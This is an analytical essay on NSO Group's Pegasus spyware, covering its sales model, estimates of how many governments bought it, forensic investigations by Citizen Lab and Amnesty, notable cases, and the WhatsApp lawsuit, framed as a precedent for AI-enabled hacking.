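# NSO Group's Pegasus spyware as a precedent for the spread of AI-enabled hacking tools

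## What Pegasus is, how it spread, and Deibert's account of why

Pegasus is phone-hacking software that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, many of which could not have built such a tool themselves. People who worry about AI-enabled hacking cite Pegasus as a precedent because AI may give similar capabilities to many more actors, including ones far smaller than a state.

The official British view is also that governments bought what they could not build. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote in 2023 that the commercial market offered "dozens of states without a skills base" affordable access to a capability that would otherwise take decades to develop. Breaking Defense's *Nearly 100 countries have acquired cellphone spyware ‘and they’re using it’* (2025) reproduces the passage. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab,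 a University of Toronto group that investigates the hacking of journalists and activists, told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence that these governments may lack a supply of trained scientists and engineers, but "they do have checkbooks". He calls the product mercenary spyware, meaning hacking and surveillance software that a private company sells, mostly to governments. Researchers use the arms-control term "proliferation" for the spread of such a capability to actors who could not have built it.

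### How the software gets in, and what it does there

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to make a device do something its owner has not allowed. Software makers fix flaws once they learn of them, so the valuable ones are zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. The term also refers to exploits that use such flaws. A modern phone isolates its apps from each other and from the core of the operating system, so an attacker usually has to link several exploits into a chain. The first gives access to, say, a messaging app, and the later ones extend that access until the spyware runs close to the core.

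Older attacks needed the victim to do something, usually tap a link in a plausible text message. A zero-click attack works without the victim tapping, opening or answering anything, so the usual advice about suspicious links is no protection. Feldstein and Kot (2023) explain in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* that the operator sends a message through an app such as iMessage or WhatsApp and can then take over the whole device. The Citizen Lab's director, Ronald Deibert (2022), reported in *Subversion Inc* that the latest version of Pegasus his colleagues had captured was both zero-click and zero-day. It used flaws that Apple did not know about, so keeping an iPhone up to date did not help either.

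Once Pegasus is running, its operator can copy messages, photos and files, track the phone's location, and switch on the microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging does not prevent this. End-to-end encryption scrambles messages while they travel between phones, but the receiving phone has to unscramble them for its owner, and spyware that controls the phone can read them there. It can also read what the owner types before the app encrypts it. Police and intelligence agencies want such tools partly because encryption means they learn much less from tapping the network than they used to.

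### How NSO sells it

NSO sells governments something closer to a subscription than a weapon. It employs highly trained engineers to find software flaws. The Atlantic Council's March 2026 brief *Mythical Beasts* reports that spyware vendors can also buy exploits from brokers, who buy them from independent researchers and resell them, sometimes through several other brokers. The vendor combines the exploits with its spyware and licenses the result to a state agency, along with training, upgrades and technical support.

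Customers need the vendor's continuing support. When Apple or Google fixes a flaw, the exploit that used it stops working on updated phones, and the customer's licence is worth very little unless the vendor has a replacement ready. The customer gets to use the spyware but doesn't gain the knowledge behind it, so it depends on the vendor for as long as it wants to keep spying.

NSO's first sale to a government was reportedly to Mexico, in 2011. The end users there were government bodies, as NSO's model requires, but private firms acted as intermediaries. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identifies ten resellers or brokers of spyware in Mexico alone, and Mexican government documents show that Pegasus reached state buyers through them. Some of the contracts appear to have disguised both the product and NSO's part in the deal.

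NSO says its purpose is to help governments fight terrorism and serious crime, and it defended itself on those grounds in 2022. It added that it cannot see how customers use its product, though it had ended contracts when it found misuse. If it cannot see this, it presumably learns of most misuse from others.

### Deibert's argument

"Subversion Inc." appeared in the *Journal of Democracy* in April 2022 and grew out of a lecture Deibert gave in December 2021. It covers more than phones but opens with a Pegasus case. In August 2020, Citizen Lab researcher Bill Marczak was investigating espionage against a dissident from the United Arab Emirates living in Britain when he noticed that someone was also targeting internet addresses belonging to a prominent British law firm. The trail led to Princess Haya, who was fighting her former husband in the British courts for custody of their children.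 He is Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid al-Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the UAE. Pegasus had infected phones belonging to the princess, several people close to her and her lawyer Fiona Shackleton, a sitting member of the House of Lords. In October 2021 the High Court found the sheikh responsible for the hacking. Deibert writes that a product for investigating crime and terrorism had become "a billionaire's tool in a private legal battle".

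Deibert classes this as subversion, which he defines as organized activity that secretly and deliberately causes legitimate political institutions to decay from within. States have always practised it, but it used to be slow, expensive and dangerous. It required trained people willing to work undercover in hostile territory, and exposure could mean prison or death for the agents and an international crisis for their government. Only a few rich states did much of it. Deibert argues that three developments, none intended for this purpose, have made subversion cheaper and less risky.

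The broadest development is neoliberal globalization. Deregulation and privatization from the late 1970s, followed by the scramble for state assets after the Soviet collapse and new wealth in China and the Gulf, produced a transnational class of very rich people with close ties to authoritarian governments. A service industry of lawyers, shell companies and offshore banks grew up around them and can hide who owns what and who pays whom. The second development is the rise of firms that sell covert work. Retired intelligence officers founded many of them, and clients often hire them through law firms or private investigators so they can deny it later. Deibert calls the result privatized subversion, meaning that private firms now sell covert work that states once did themselves. The last development is an insecure digital environment. Phones collect an extraordinary amount of information about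 their owners, software makers put new features ahead of security, and governments add to the insecurity by buying up software flaws for their own use.

Deibert supports the second of these much better than the first. He can name the firms, their products and quite a few of their clients. Globalization does explain why there are wealthy customers with secrets to keep and easy ways to pay discreetly, but it began decades before anyone sold spyware for smartphones. It also fits poorly with the case of Israel, the leading exporter, where by Deibert's own account the government promoted private intelligence start-ups. The government also licenses their exports, so its role looks more like industrial policy than a retreat of the state.

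Deibert's clearest example of a state buying what it could not build is Ethiopia, which used software from another Israeli company, Cyberbit. Ethiopia is a poor country where about a quarter of the population had internet access when he wrote, and its government had mostly been unable to conduct signals intelligence (the interception of communications). The Citizen Lab showed in 2017 that Cyberbit's software let Ethiopian officials spy on dozens of people in more than twenty countries at once. Deibert writes that such regimes buy signals intelligence "off the shelf".

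Deibert goes further and writes that anyone with enough money can now hire a "private Mossad". Private clients could certainly buy hacking in 2022, but his article has thinner evidence that they could buy spyware of the Pegasus class. The sheikh's motive was private, but he was also a head of government using a tool that NSO sells to states. The closest example of non-state use is in Mexico, where, Deibert writes, front companies and corrupt entrepreneurs brokered sales of Pegasus that ended up serving drug cartels. His best example of a purely private operation involves BellTroX, a tiny company in Delhi that somebody hired to target campaigners who accused Exxon of hiding what it knew about climate change. BellTroX used emails that led to fake login pages, which is ordinary phishing and requires a careless victim but no zero-day.

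Deibert's remedies begin with exposure, through investigative journalism and technical research like his own group's. He then turns to legal measures: prosecution of the firms, sanctions under the US Global Magnitsky Act, export controls with human-rights conditions, deny lists, and civil suits like those WhatsApp and Apple had brought against NSO. He wants investors to check what they are funding, and technology companies to face heavy liability for careless engineering. Democracies would also have to oversee their own intelligence agencies more strictly, including which surveillance companies they buy from. He says most of these measures are already available, but the political will and resources to use them are missing.

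Deibert barely discusses AI in the article. He lists artificial superintelligence, with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change, among the catastrophic risks that societies will handle worse if subversion has weakened their institutions. He also mentions deepfakes as a cheap new means of disinformation. He does not argue that AI will make hacking easier or more widespread, but others have. Feldstein and Kot made an early and very brief version of that argument in a March 2023 paper, noting that researchers had already got ChatGPT, then a few months old, to write phishing emails and malicious code.

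### Maschmeyer's objection

Part of Deibert's account of subversion comes from the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who draws a nearly opposite lesson from it. Both hold that subversion works by exploiting a system's weaknesses to turn it against its owner. In "The Subversive Trilemma", published in *International Security* in 2021, Maschmeyer argues that covert cyber operations must trade off speed, intensity and control. Operators in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they are more likely to trip an alarm or cause unintended effects. Operators who want a large effect need deeper access, which takes longer and gives the victim more chances to notice. Operations that are fast, powerful and controllable at once are therefore rare, and hacking has less strategic value than its reputation suggests.

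Deibert responds in an endnote that Maschmeyer looks narrowly at computer hacking, while his own analysis is broader and reaches a different conclusion. This is partly fair, since influence campaigns and private investigators are a large part of what Deibert describes. But the response does not address the trade-off itself, and it is least useful for Pegasus, because Pegasus is computer hacking.

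A better answer is probably that Pegasus customers want to read a phone quietly without damaging anything, so they need little of what Maschmeyer calls intensity. Customers who buy a working exploit also skip the slow part, because the vendor has done the research once for all of them. The trade-off remains, since a tool used by many customers leaves traces in many places and one careless customer can expose it for all the others, but much of the burden moves from the government to the company. If that is right, Maschmeyer's argument is a stronger reason to limit expectations of sabotage by hacking than to worry less about espionage for sale.

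### How many governments have bought it

Deibert calls the market an expanding one. Several organisations have tried to measure it, and they have not all counted the same thing.

Feldstein and Kot, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, used public reports to compile an inventory of governments that had contracted with commercial surveillance firms between 2011 and 2023. They found at least 74, and classed 44 as autocracies and 30 as democracies. Fifty-six of the 74 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. An earlier version of the inventory, from December 2020, listed 65 governments. The increase is weak evidence that more governments were buying, because journalists investigated the industry much more closely between the two versions.

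The figure of 74 also includes governments that bought digital forensics tools, which extract data from a phone the police already have, so it is not a count of governments that can hack a phone remotely. On the other hand, the inventory probably omits customers of more discreet vendors, because it relies on what journalists uncovered, and they uncovered most about NSO, the German firm FinFisher and the Italian firm Hacking Team, which lost 400 gigabytes of internal files to a hacker in 2015.

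The Carnegie data show rather well that governments keep buying spyware when a vendor fails. FinFisher shut down in 2022 and Hacking Team never really recovered from its leak, but NSO, Cytrox and Candiru still found government buyers. Feldstein and Kot also describe a lower tier of the trade, in which a hacking group based in Pakistan slightly altered a free spying tool from the code-sharing site GitHub and used it against officials and activists.

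*Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, published in September 2024 by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, covers 435 entities on the supply side of the spyware market in 42 countries. Only 49 of the entities are spyware vendors. The largest group is 179 individual people, and another 95 are investors. The rest are subsidiaries, suppliers, partners and holding companies. The 42 countries are where these people and companies are based, regardless of where the buyers are.

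Roberts, Herr and colleagues (2024) started that dataset with a list of the most visible vendors, taken mainly from Amnesty International, the Citizen Lab, Carnegie and the press. They then searched company registers for connections and required at least two open sources for each entity. The dataset would therefore miss any firm that investigators haven't noticed and that has no traceable link to a known one. It also isn't independent of Carnegie's dataset, so their agreement that the industry is large is weaker evidence than it might seem.

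The 2025 follow-up brought the total to 561 entities in 46 countries. Most of the increase comes from better detection. Only 43 of the 130 additions were new in 2024, and just four were vendors. The additions include the Mexican resellers of Pegasus, which had been in business since at least 2011. Graham and colleagues also treated a company as still active in 2024 if they found no sign that it had closed, so the count will include some defunct firms. Their most striking evidence of growth is that the number of US-based investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31, with all 20 newcomers arriving in 2024. The March 2026 brief on brokers and resellers draws on interviews and existing documents and focuses on how intermediaries work.

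Estimates of the market's size in dollars are less reliable. Feldstein and Kot put global sales at more than $12 billion, a figure that many others repeat. The Atlantic Council traced it to a 2019 *New York Times* article that gave no source.

Intelligence agencies can see purchases that the press never reports. The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns* reports an April 2023 assessment by Britain's NCSC that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade. The assessment drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. In January 2025 Michael Casey, head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, put the number at "nearly 100". He also said that criminal and ransomware groups could increasingly get such tools, though Breaking Defense quotes no example from him. In April 2026 Britain's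 NCSC raised its own figure to about 100. UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of a Politico story, and SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) both report the figure, but neither explains how the NCSC reached it. The NCSC has described its threat assessments only in general terms, as answers to difficult and uncertain questions that use "all-source information".

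New customers may well explain some of the rise from 80 to 100 in three years, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 2023 figure covered everyone who had bought spyware in the previous decade, a total that can grow even when old customers drop out. The 2026 figure refers to "cyber intrusion software", which may be a wider category. The American estimate had already reached nearly 100 fifteen months before the 2026 figure, so either the growth came before 2025 or the two governments count differently.

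The evidence for the market's breadth is stronger than the evidence for its rate of growth. Counts that rest partly on different evidence put the number of buying governments between 74 and 100, a large share of the world's states. The Atlantic Council's dataset has no information on how much those governments use what they bought, and Carnegie's inventory gives a government that signed one contract in 2012 and let it lapse the same weight as one that hacks its critics every week.

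## What examined phones and a leaked list established

Market surveys show how many governments bought spyware, but most of what outsiders know about whom those governments spied on comes from the Citizen Lab and Amnesty International's Security Lab, which examine the phones of people who suspect an attack.

### How the labs identify Pegasus

An investigation usually starts with a warning, which in the early years was often a text message with a suspicious link. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the UAE, received one on 10 August 2016 and forwarded it to Bill Marczak at the Citizen Lab instead of tapping the link (Deibert 2025). The lab opened the link on its own phone and captured a working copy of Pegasus and the three zero-day exploits that delivered it. Apple fixed the flaws within about ten days, but researchers still had the copy, and much of the later work depends on it.

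Zero-click attacks leave the victim with no suspicious message to forward, so the warning now often comes from Apple, which notifies customers when it believes someone has targeted them with mercenary spyware. WhatsApp sent similar warnings after an attack on roughly 1,400 devices through its service in 2019. A notification is good evidence of targeting, but it doesn't show that the attack worked, and it can arrive months late.

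The lab then asks for a backup of the phone or its diagnostic logs. An iPhone records which processes (running programs) have used the network and when, and which accounts have contacted apps such as iMessage. Android phones keep far fewer such records, so finding no trace of Pegasus on one is only weak evidence that it wasn't infected.

Next the researchers look for forensic indicators, which are traces such as a process name or server address that tie a device to known spyware. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) explains where its indicators came from. On 11 February 2019 the iPhone of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist, stored an icon from a server that Amnesty had linked to Pegasus. Three seconds later a process called "bh" ran, and 27 seconds after that another process ran that Amnesty could not match to any Apple software. "bh" had also run on the phone of the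 Moroccan activist Maati Monjib. Amnesty collected the other unfamiliar process names that repeatedly appeared after "bh" and searched for them on phones from other countries. Many were real Apple process names with a few letters changed.

This method could easily become circular. Amnesty tied one new server to NSO partly through the traces that appeared after a phone visited it, and tied traces to NSO partly through their timing after such visits. The copy from 2016 provides independent evidence, because its code also refers to "bh" and it came from a different attack in a different country.

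By 2021, NSO had adapted Pegasus to hide its traces by deleting its process names from one table in the phone's records, but the matching entries remained in another. Amnesty found no such mismatch on clean iPhones, so the mismatch became another sign of infection. Pegasus also seems to have stopped surviving a restart, so investigators can rarely recover the program itself. A phone without traces may never have had Pegasus on it, or may have lost the evidence.

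The labs also search for the servers that Pegasus uses to infect phones and collect their data. For years, anyone scanning the internet could recognise these servers by their encryption settings. NSO made the search easier by reusing two web domains that the Citizen Lab had already exposed. In 2018 the lab found 1,091 servers and sorted them into 36 separate Pegasus systems, which it took to belong to different customers. It then queried internet providers' address-lookup systems to see whether any device on their networks had recently looked up those servers, as an infected phone regularly does. Citizen Lab's *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018) reports that this revealed suspected infections at 120 providers in 45 countries.

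That figure refers to the countries where infected phones seemed to be. Ten of the operators appeared to be watching phones in more than one country, so a country on the map need not have been a customer. The scan could not count victims, and a phone that routes its traffic through another country will show up in the wrong place.

Finally, Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) confirmed infections in four of the phone backups that its researchers received without any information about the owners. The researchers had also compiled their own list of Pegasus process names, which included 28 of the 45 names in Amnesty's draft, and they had never seen a legitimate app use any of the 45. The two labs' work was not completely separate, since they had exchanged lists of Pegasus domains in July 2020, but Amnesty could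 hardly have produced that overlap by accident.

In 2021, while re-examining a backup from a Saudi activist's iPhone, the Citizen Lab found files from a zero-click iMessage exploit. It sent them to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later. Google's security researchers then analysed the exploit as well. With the files, both companies could examine the exploit directly rather than rely on the lab's interpretation of a log.

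### Infection, product and customer

The labs usually publish three findings together. The evidence is strongest that spyware infected the phone, weaker that the spyware was Pegasus, and weakest that a particular government was responsible.

Examined phones often show an infection almost minute by minute. Amnesty found that on 17 May 2021 an unfamiliar account sent a burst of iMessage attachments to a Rwandan activist's iPhone, but it found no sign that the attack succeeded. On 23 June another burst led to crashes, then an unexplained network request and, within fifteen minutes, processes with known Pegasus names. Amnesty counts only the June attack as an infection.

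Investigators can be sure that an attack took place without being sure whose product was used. Several groups that examined an early Serbian case found a technique consistent with Pegasus but too few indicators to confirm it, according to an account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. A later case was easier to attribute. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports that two journalists received Viber messages from an unknown number, with links to a domain that Amnesty already associated with Pegasus. That evidence identifies the product well, but it shows only an attempted infection.

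The hardest part is identifying which government was responsible. NSO says it sells only to state agencies, so a Pegasus infection points to some government, but phones do not record which one. The labs group attacks that share servers or Apple accounts, treat each group as one operator, and ask whose interests the operator's choice of victims would serve. In January 2022 the Citizen Lab and the digital rights group Access Now reported that Pegasus had infected the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador between July 2020 and November 2021. Amnesty's lab confirmed a sample of the cases. One operator worked almost entirely inside the country, and many of the victims were reporting on President Nayib Bukele's government. The researchers considered this circumstantial evidence strong, but they had no conclusive technical link to the government, which denied being an NSO customer.

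### Jamal Khashoggi's circle

Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. Many accounts say or imply that Pegasus helped them. The forensic record includes three people close to him, and the evidence for each differs considerably.

Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Quebec, was a close friend and confidant of Khashoggi, Deibert told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca. The Citizen Lab's scan had found one suspected infection in Quebec, linked to an operator the lab had already tied to Saudi Arabia. In the evenings, the suspected device moved between a home internet provider and a university network. Researchers searched the Saudi diaspora for someone whose routine fitted, and Abdulaziz's movements matched on two specific days. His phone also held a fake parcel notification from the summer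 of 2018 containing a Pegasus link. The Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone, and published its findings on 1 October, the day before Khashoggi's murder. It also wrote that it could not prove Abdulaziz had tapped the link and had no forensic data from the phone proving an infection. The conclusion is still persuasive, because any other victim would have to have made the same unusual movements and been of the same interest to the Saudi state.

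Amnesty's Security Lab examined the iPhone of Hatice Cengiz, Khashoggi's fiancée, and found that Pegasus had infected it on 6 October 2018, four days after his death. This is direct forensic evidence, but an infection on that date cannot have helped anyone plan the killing.

The evidence shows attempts to install Pegasus on the phone of Khashoggi's wife, Hanan Elatr. Amnesty found text messages with Pegasus links on her Android phone, the last from April 2018. Marczak later examined her devices for the *Washington Post*, which reported in December 2021 that somebody had typed the address of a Pegasus site into her phone's browser in April 2018, while UAE officials were holding her and her phones. He could not determine whether the installation succeeded. The customer would have been the UAE, a different government from the one whose agents killed Khashoggi.

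NSO denies that its technology had any connection with the murder, and says its own checks found no use of Pegasus against Khashoggi or Elatr. It has not published records that would let outsiders verify this. No one has publicly shown that Khashoggi's own phones were infected. He left them with Cengiz before entering the consulate, Turkish investigators took them, and Turkey has released no forensic results. Pegasus could most plausibly have contributed to the murder through spyware on Abdulaziz's phone, which would have exposed what Khashoggi wrote to him. It is unknown whether Saudi officials used those messages in deciding to kill Khashoggi.

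### The Pegasus Project

In July 2021 Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit that continues the work of threatened and murdered journalists, began publishing an investigation based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. More than 80 journalists from 17 media organisations in ten countries took part, and Amnesty's Security Lab did the forensic work. The consortium believed that the numbers belonged to people of interest to NSO's customers, who had selected them from 2016 onwards.

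Amnesty examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. It found successful infections on 23 and signs of an attempt on another 14, which gives the widely quoted total of 37 phones with traces of Pegasus. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. None of the 15 Android phones showed a successful infection, which probably reflects Android's less detailed records more than its security.

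The sample doesn't support applying that share to the whole list, which would mean Pegasus attacked more than 27,000 people. The 67 owners were people whom journalists could identify and reach, who already had reason to suspect an attack, and who agreed to hand over a phone. Most were journalists, activists or others in public life, and they may well have been more likely to be targeted than the typical person on the list. On the other hand, some of the inconclusive phones may also have been infected.

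A number's presence on the list also does not mean that anyone hacked the phone. *Morocco Denied Using Pegasus. Documents and Insider Accounts Tell a Different Story* (Bautista, Layan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best illustration. It identifies eight numbers on the list that belonged to five officers of the DGST, Morocco's domestic intelligence agency. One officer's number was entered on 26 occasions between 2017 and 2019, apparently because the agency was testing the software on its own staff. The consortium attributes roughly a quarter of the list to Morocco, which is close to 13,000 numbers according to this article and just over 12,000 according to its companion piece.

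NSO disputes the list. In 2021 it said the consortium had misread the data, which might have come from a commercial service that checks whether phone numbers are active, and that its customers had targeted far fewer than 50,000 people. Shalev Hulio, the company's co-founder, told Bautista and colleagues that several key claims were "factually incorrect and simply false".

On some phones, Amnesty found that Pegasus activity began within seconds of the time recorded next to the number on the list, which would not happen if the list had no connection to Pegasus. The company may still be right about the scale, and its lookup explanation fits part of the evidence, since an operator might well check that a phone is active before attacking it. The safest reading is that the list contains people whom customers considered, tested or attacked, in unknown proportions.

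### Disputes over the forensics

The most developed methodological criticism concerns the Citizen Lab's April 2022 study of Catalonia. The lab reported that at least 65 people connected with the region's independence movement or its civil society had been targeted with mercenary spyware, nearly all of them with Pegasus, and it confirmed infections on the phones of 51. José Javier Olivas Osuna, a political scientist at Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, objected that people in the movement had helped find the participants, that one of the report's authors was too close to the movement, and that the lab had not released the data others would need to repeat the analysis.

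The lab stood by its findings. It cited Amnesty's Security Lab, which had independently confirmed infections in a sample of the cases, and its own duty to protect participants' private data. The objection about recruitment is sound against using the study to estimate how common such hacking was in Catalonia, or whether Spain spied on separatists more than on others. It barely weakens the evidence for individual infections, because the way researchers found a phone's owner doesn't affect whether Pegasus was on the phone. The complaint about data is harder to dismiss, because checks by a friendly lab are weaker than checks by a sceptical one. Some support came from an unfriendly source in May 2022, when Spain's intelligence chief acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 independence supporters with court approval.

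The security researcher Jonathan Scott made a cruder attack on the labs. According to Morocco World News (2023), he accused them of using spyware findings as a legal defence for Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist serving a six-year sentence for rape. Radi said the relationship was consensual, and his supporters said Morocco was punishing him for his work. The dates don't fit Scott's accusation, because Amnesty published its findings about Radi's phone in June 2020, about a month before police arrested him in the rape case.

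A more serious objection critics could raise is that the traces might be planted. The alleged victim usually supplies the backup, and a skilled person could in principle add traces to it, especially since Amnesty published its list of process names online in 2021. But forging consistent records across several files would be difficult, and evidence from outside the labs makes wholesale fabrication very unlikely. Apple sends its notifications without seeing the victim's backup. France's national cybersecurity agency also found the same attacker accounts in its own investigations as Amnesty did, according to Bautista and colleagues, who reviewed the results.

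### Four cases from 2026

Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist, sat in the European Parliament until 2024. From March 2022 to July 2023 he was a substitute member of its committee investigating Pegasus and similar spyware. He contacted the Citizen Lab in May 2026, and *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected his iPhone on or around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023. In October 2022 the committee's members were exchanging drafts of their first report by text and email. Kouloglou was in hospital for surgery that month, and a journalist whose phone had been a target of a rival spyware visited him there. Apple had sent Kouloglou notifications on three dates, but he did not remember any of them.

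Scott-Railton and colleagues found no indication that the Greek government was responsible, and no reports that it had ever been an NSO customer, although it has been caught up in a spyware scandal since 2022. The account used in the October attack had also appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking exiles in Europe, and the lab believes each such account belonged to a single operator. The infections occurred in both Greece and Belgium, so the customer probably had a licence covering several EU countries. The lab named no government, and it could not tell whether the same operator was behind the infection in March.

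The Serbian case looks simpler, although the forensic evidence alone does not show who was responsible. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes the usual sequence: a member of the student protest movement received an Apple notification, and the lab examined the iPhone and confirmed a zero-click infection between December 2025 and January 2026. On 19 October, six days before national elections, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that Pegasus had been used during 2026 to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the protests.

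Smalley (2026), in *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say*, counts at least 15 people targeted with advanced spyware in Serbia that year. Most are not confirmed Pegasus infections. When the count was 14, the SHARE Foundation, the Serbian group that led the investigation, cited only Apple's notification for 11 of the devices. Smalley states as fact that the Serbian authorities have been using Pegasus against opponents. Given who was targeted, that is by far the most likely explanation, but the authorities have denied involvement in earlier cases (Associated Press, *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says*, 2026).

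In July 2026 Forbidden Stories and its partners published the account of a former officer of Morocco's DGST intelligence agency, whom they call Safir. He described how the agency bugged Radi's home, followed his friends and turned to Pegasus only after everything else had failed. According to OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* (2026), documents and other sources confirmed several parts of his account. Amnesty's new analysis found that one set of Apple accounts was used to attack Moroccan activists, French journalists, and French and Spanish politicians. For *Codename “Morgan”*, Bautista, Layan and colleagues (2026) reviewed a December 2022 memo from France's foreign intelligence service, which is in the French court file. According to the memo, Morocco began using NSO's products in 2017 or earlier, and 38 countries had bought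 Pegasus.

Morocco has always denied using Pegasus and sued Amnesty and Forbidden Stories for defamation in 2021. *Pegasus, Season Two* (2026), from the Moroccan news site Le360, dismissed the new investigation as recycled claims from one questionable source. That criticism is wrong about the shared accounts and the French memo, neither of which depends on Safir. It is stronger against the most dramatic claims, because Bautista and colleagues could not verify that Morocco obtained Pegasus through the UAE or that a royal adviser passed down the requests to spy on foreign leaders. The screenshots of the Pegasus interface they published came from Panama and only corroborate what Safir had drawn from memory.

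In Poland, the state is investigating its own former government, which gives it access to evidence that no outside lab can get. Smalley (2026) reports in *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware* that prosecutors allege the former government used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The current prime minister, Donald Tusk, says his wife, daughter and lawyer were among the victims, so he is not a neutral party. But the prosecutors' figure for this one customer is more than eight times the number of phones that Amnesty tested for the entire Pegasus Project.

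## What court records reveal, and how attempts at control have fared

Polish prosecutors are investigating a former NSO customer, while WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO itself. It filed the case in a California federal court in October 2019 over the attack on about 1,400 devices. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath before trial. WhatsApp used this process to get evidence from NSO, and much of what NSO's employees said has since become public. Reaching that stage took years because NSO first argued that a company working for foreign governments should share their immunity from lawsuits. It took that argument as far as the US Supreme Court, without success.

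### Who operated the attack

NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's app and built a modified version it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. The server sent messages containing hidden malicious code through WhatsApp's own network, which led to Pegasus being installed on the target's phone.

NSO has always said that its customers, not the company, operate Pegasus. In September 2024 it told a Thai court hearing an activist's lawsuit that it "does not operate or utilize its products". The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* reports that people who had worked for NSO described a larger role for the company under oath. Josh Shaner, formerly of NSO's American affiliate, said that a customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. Yaron Shohat, now the chief executive, testified that installing Pegasus through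 WhatsApp was a matter for NSO and its system. Another executive, Ramon Eshkar, said that NSO obtained the WhatsApp accounts used in the attacks and controlled the servers that delivered Pegasus and passed the stolen data to customers.

WhatsApp's lawyers picked these quotations and concluded from them that the customer's role was "minimal". That goes a little far, since the customer chose whose number to enter, the decision that matters most to a victim. NSO stood by its position, including its claim that its staff have no access to the intelligence the system gathers. The two accounts can be reconciled, since customers chose the targets and NSO ran the system. The quoted testimony does not show anyone at NSO reading a target's messages. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, thinks NSO may have been able to, because the data passed through infrastructure it controlled. The Polish investigation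 has since produced the stronger allegation that NSO had "full access" to data its spyware collected.

NSO could cut customers off. Kirchgaessner (2024), in *NSO – not government clients – operates its spyware*, reported that an employee acknowledged ten cases of abuse so severe that the company disconnected the service, including the hacking of Princess Haya. If each case involved a different customer, NSO disconnected about a quarter of the 38 countries that, according to the French intelligence memo, had bought Pegasus by late 2022. But one customer could account for several cases, and nobody outside NSO knows how many complaints it investigated and rejected.

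NSO kept attacking WhatsApp after being sued. WhatsApp had disabled one NSO attack in 2018 and another, which led to the lawsuit, in May 2019. According to a WhatsApp filing covered in CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued*, NSO then built a third and used it until at least May 2020, about seven months into the case. In June 2020 NSO's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the request for an injunction on the ground that the danger had passed: "And since May 13, 2019? Nothing." WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025) quotes that line. Read strictly, the lawyers were describing what WhatsApp had alleged, and WhatsApp says the later attacks came to light through pre-trial evidence.

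By 2024 NSO hardly disputed the general picture. When a lawyer asked Tamir Gazneli, its head of research and development, whether the company still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security, he answered "this is our business". Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025) reports that NSO admitted spending tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to install its spyware, including through browsers and operating systems. WhatsApp's fixes therefore closed only one of several routes for installing it.

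### What customers paid

NSO's vice-president of global business operations testified that European governments paid a "standard price" of $7 million between 2018 and 2020 to hack 15 devices at a time. Reuters' *Meta suit against Israel’s NSO offered rare insight into world of cyberespionage* also reports her saying that hacking phones outside the customer's own country cost another $1 million or $2 million. A damages expert gave a similar figure of up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to use the WhatsApp attacks.

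Seven million dollars for 15 devices is about $467,000 per slot, or between $533,000 and $600,000 with the foreign add-on. A customer that had finished with one phone could use the slot for another, so the price per victim depended on how often it changed targets. If the $7 million bought a year's use, a customer that changed all its targets every month could hack 180 phones at about $39,000 each, while one that watched the same 15 people all year would pay $467,000 for each. The figure doesn't measure what it cost NSO to develop an attack, since the company spread that cost over all its customers, and governments outside Europe may have paid quite different prices.

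The price helps explain who could buy Pegasus, since almost any government can afford $7 million. But so can many companies, rich individuals and criminal groups. NSO's policy of selling only to states and Israel's control over NSO's exports probably did more than the price to keep most of them out.

### From a $168 million verdict to a failed contempt motion

In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and California computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service, leaving only the damages for a jury to decide. In May 2025, the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, the full amount requested, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, about $168 million in total. Meta called the verdict a critical deterrent.

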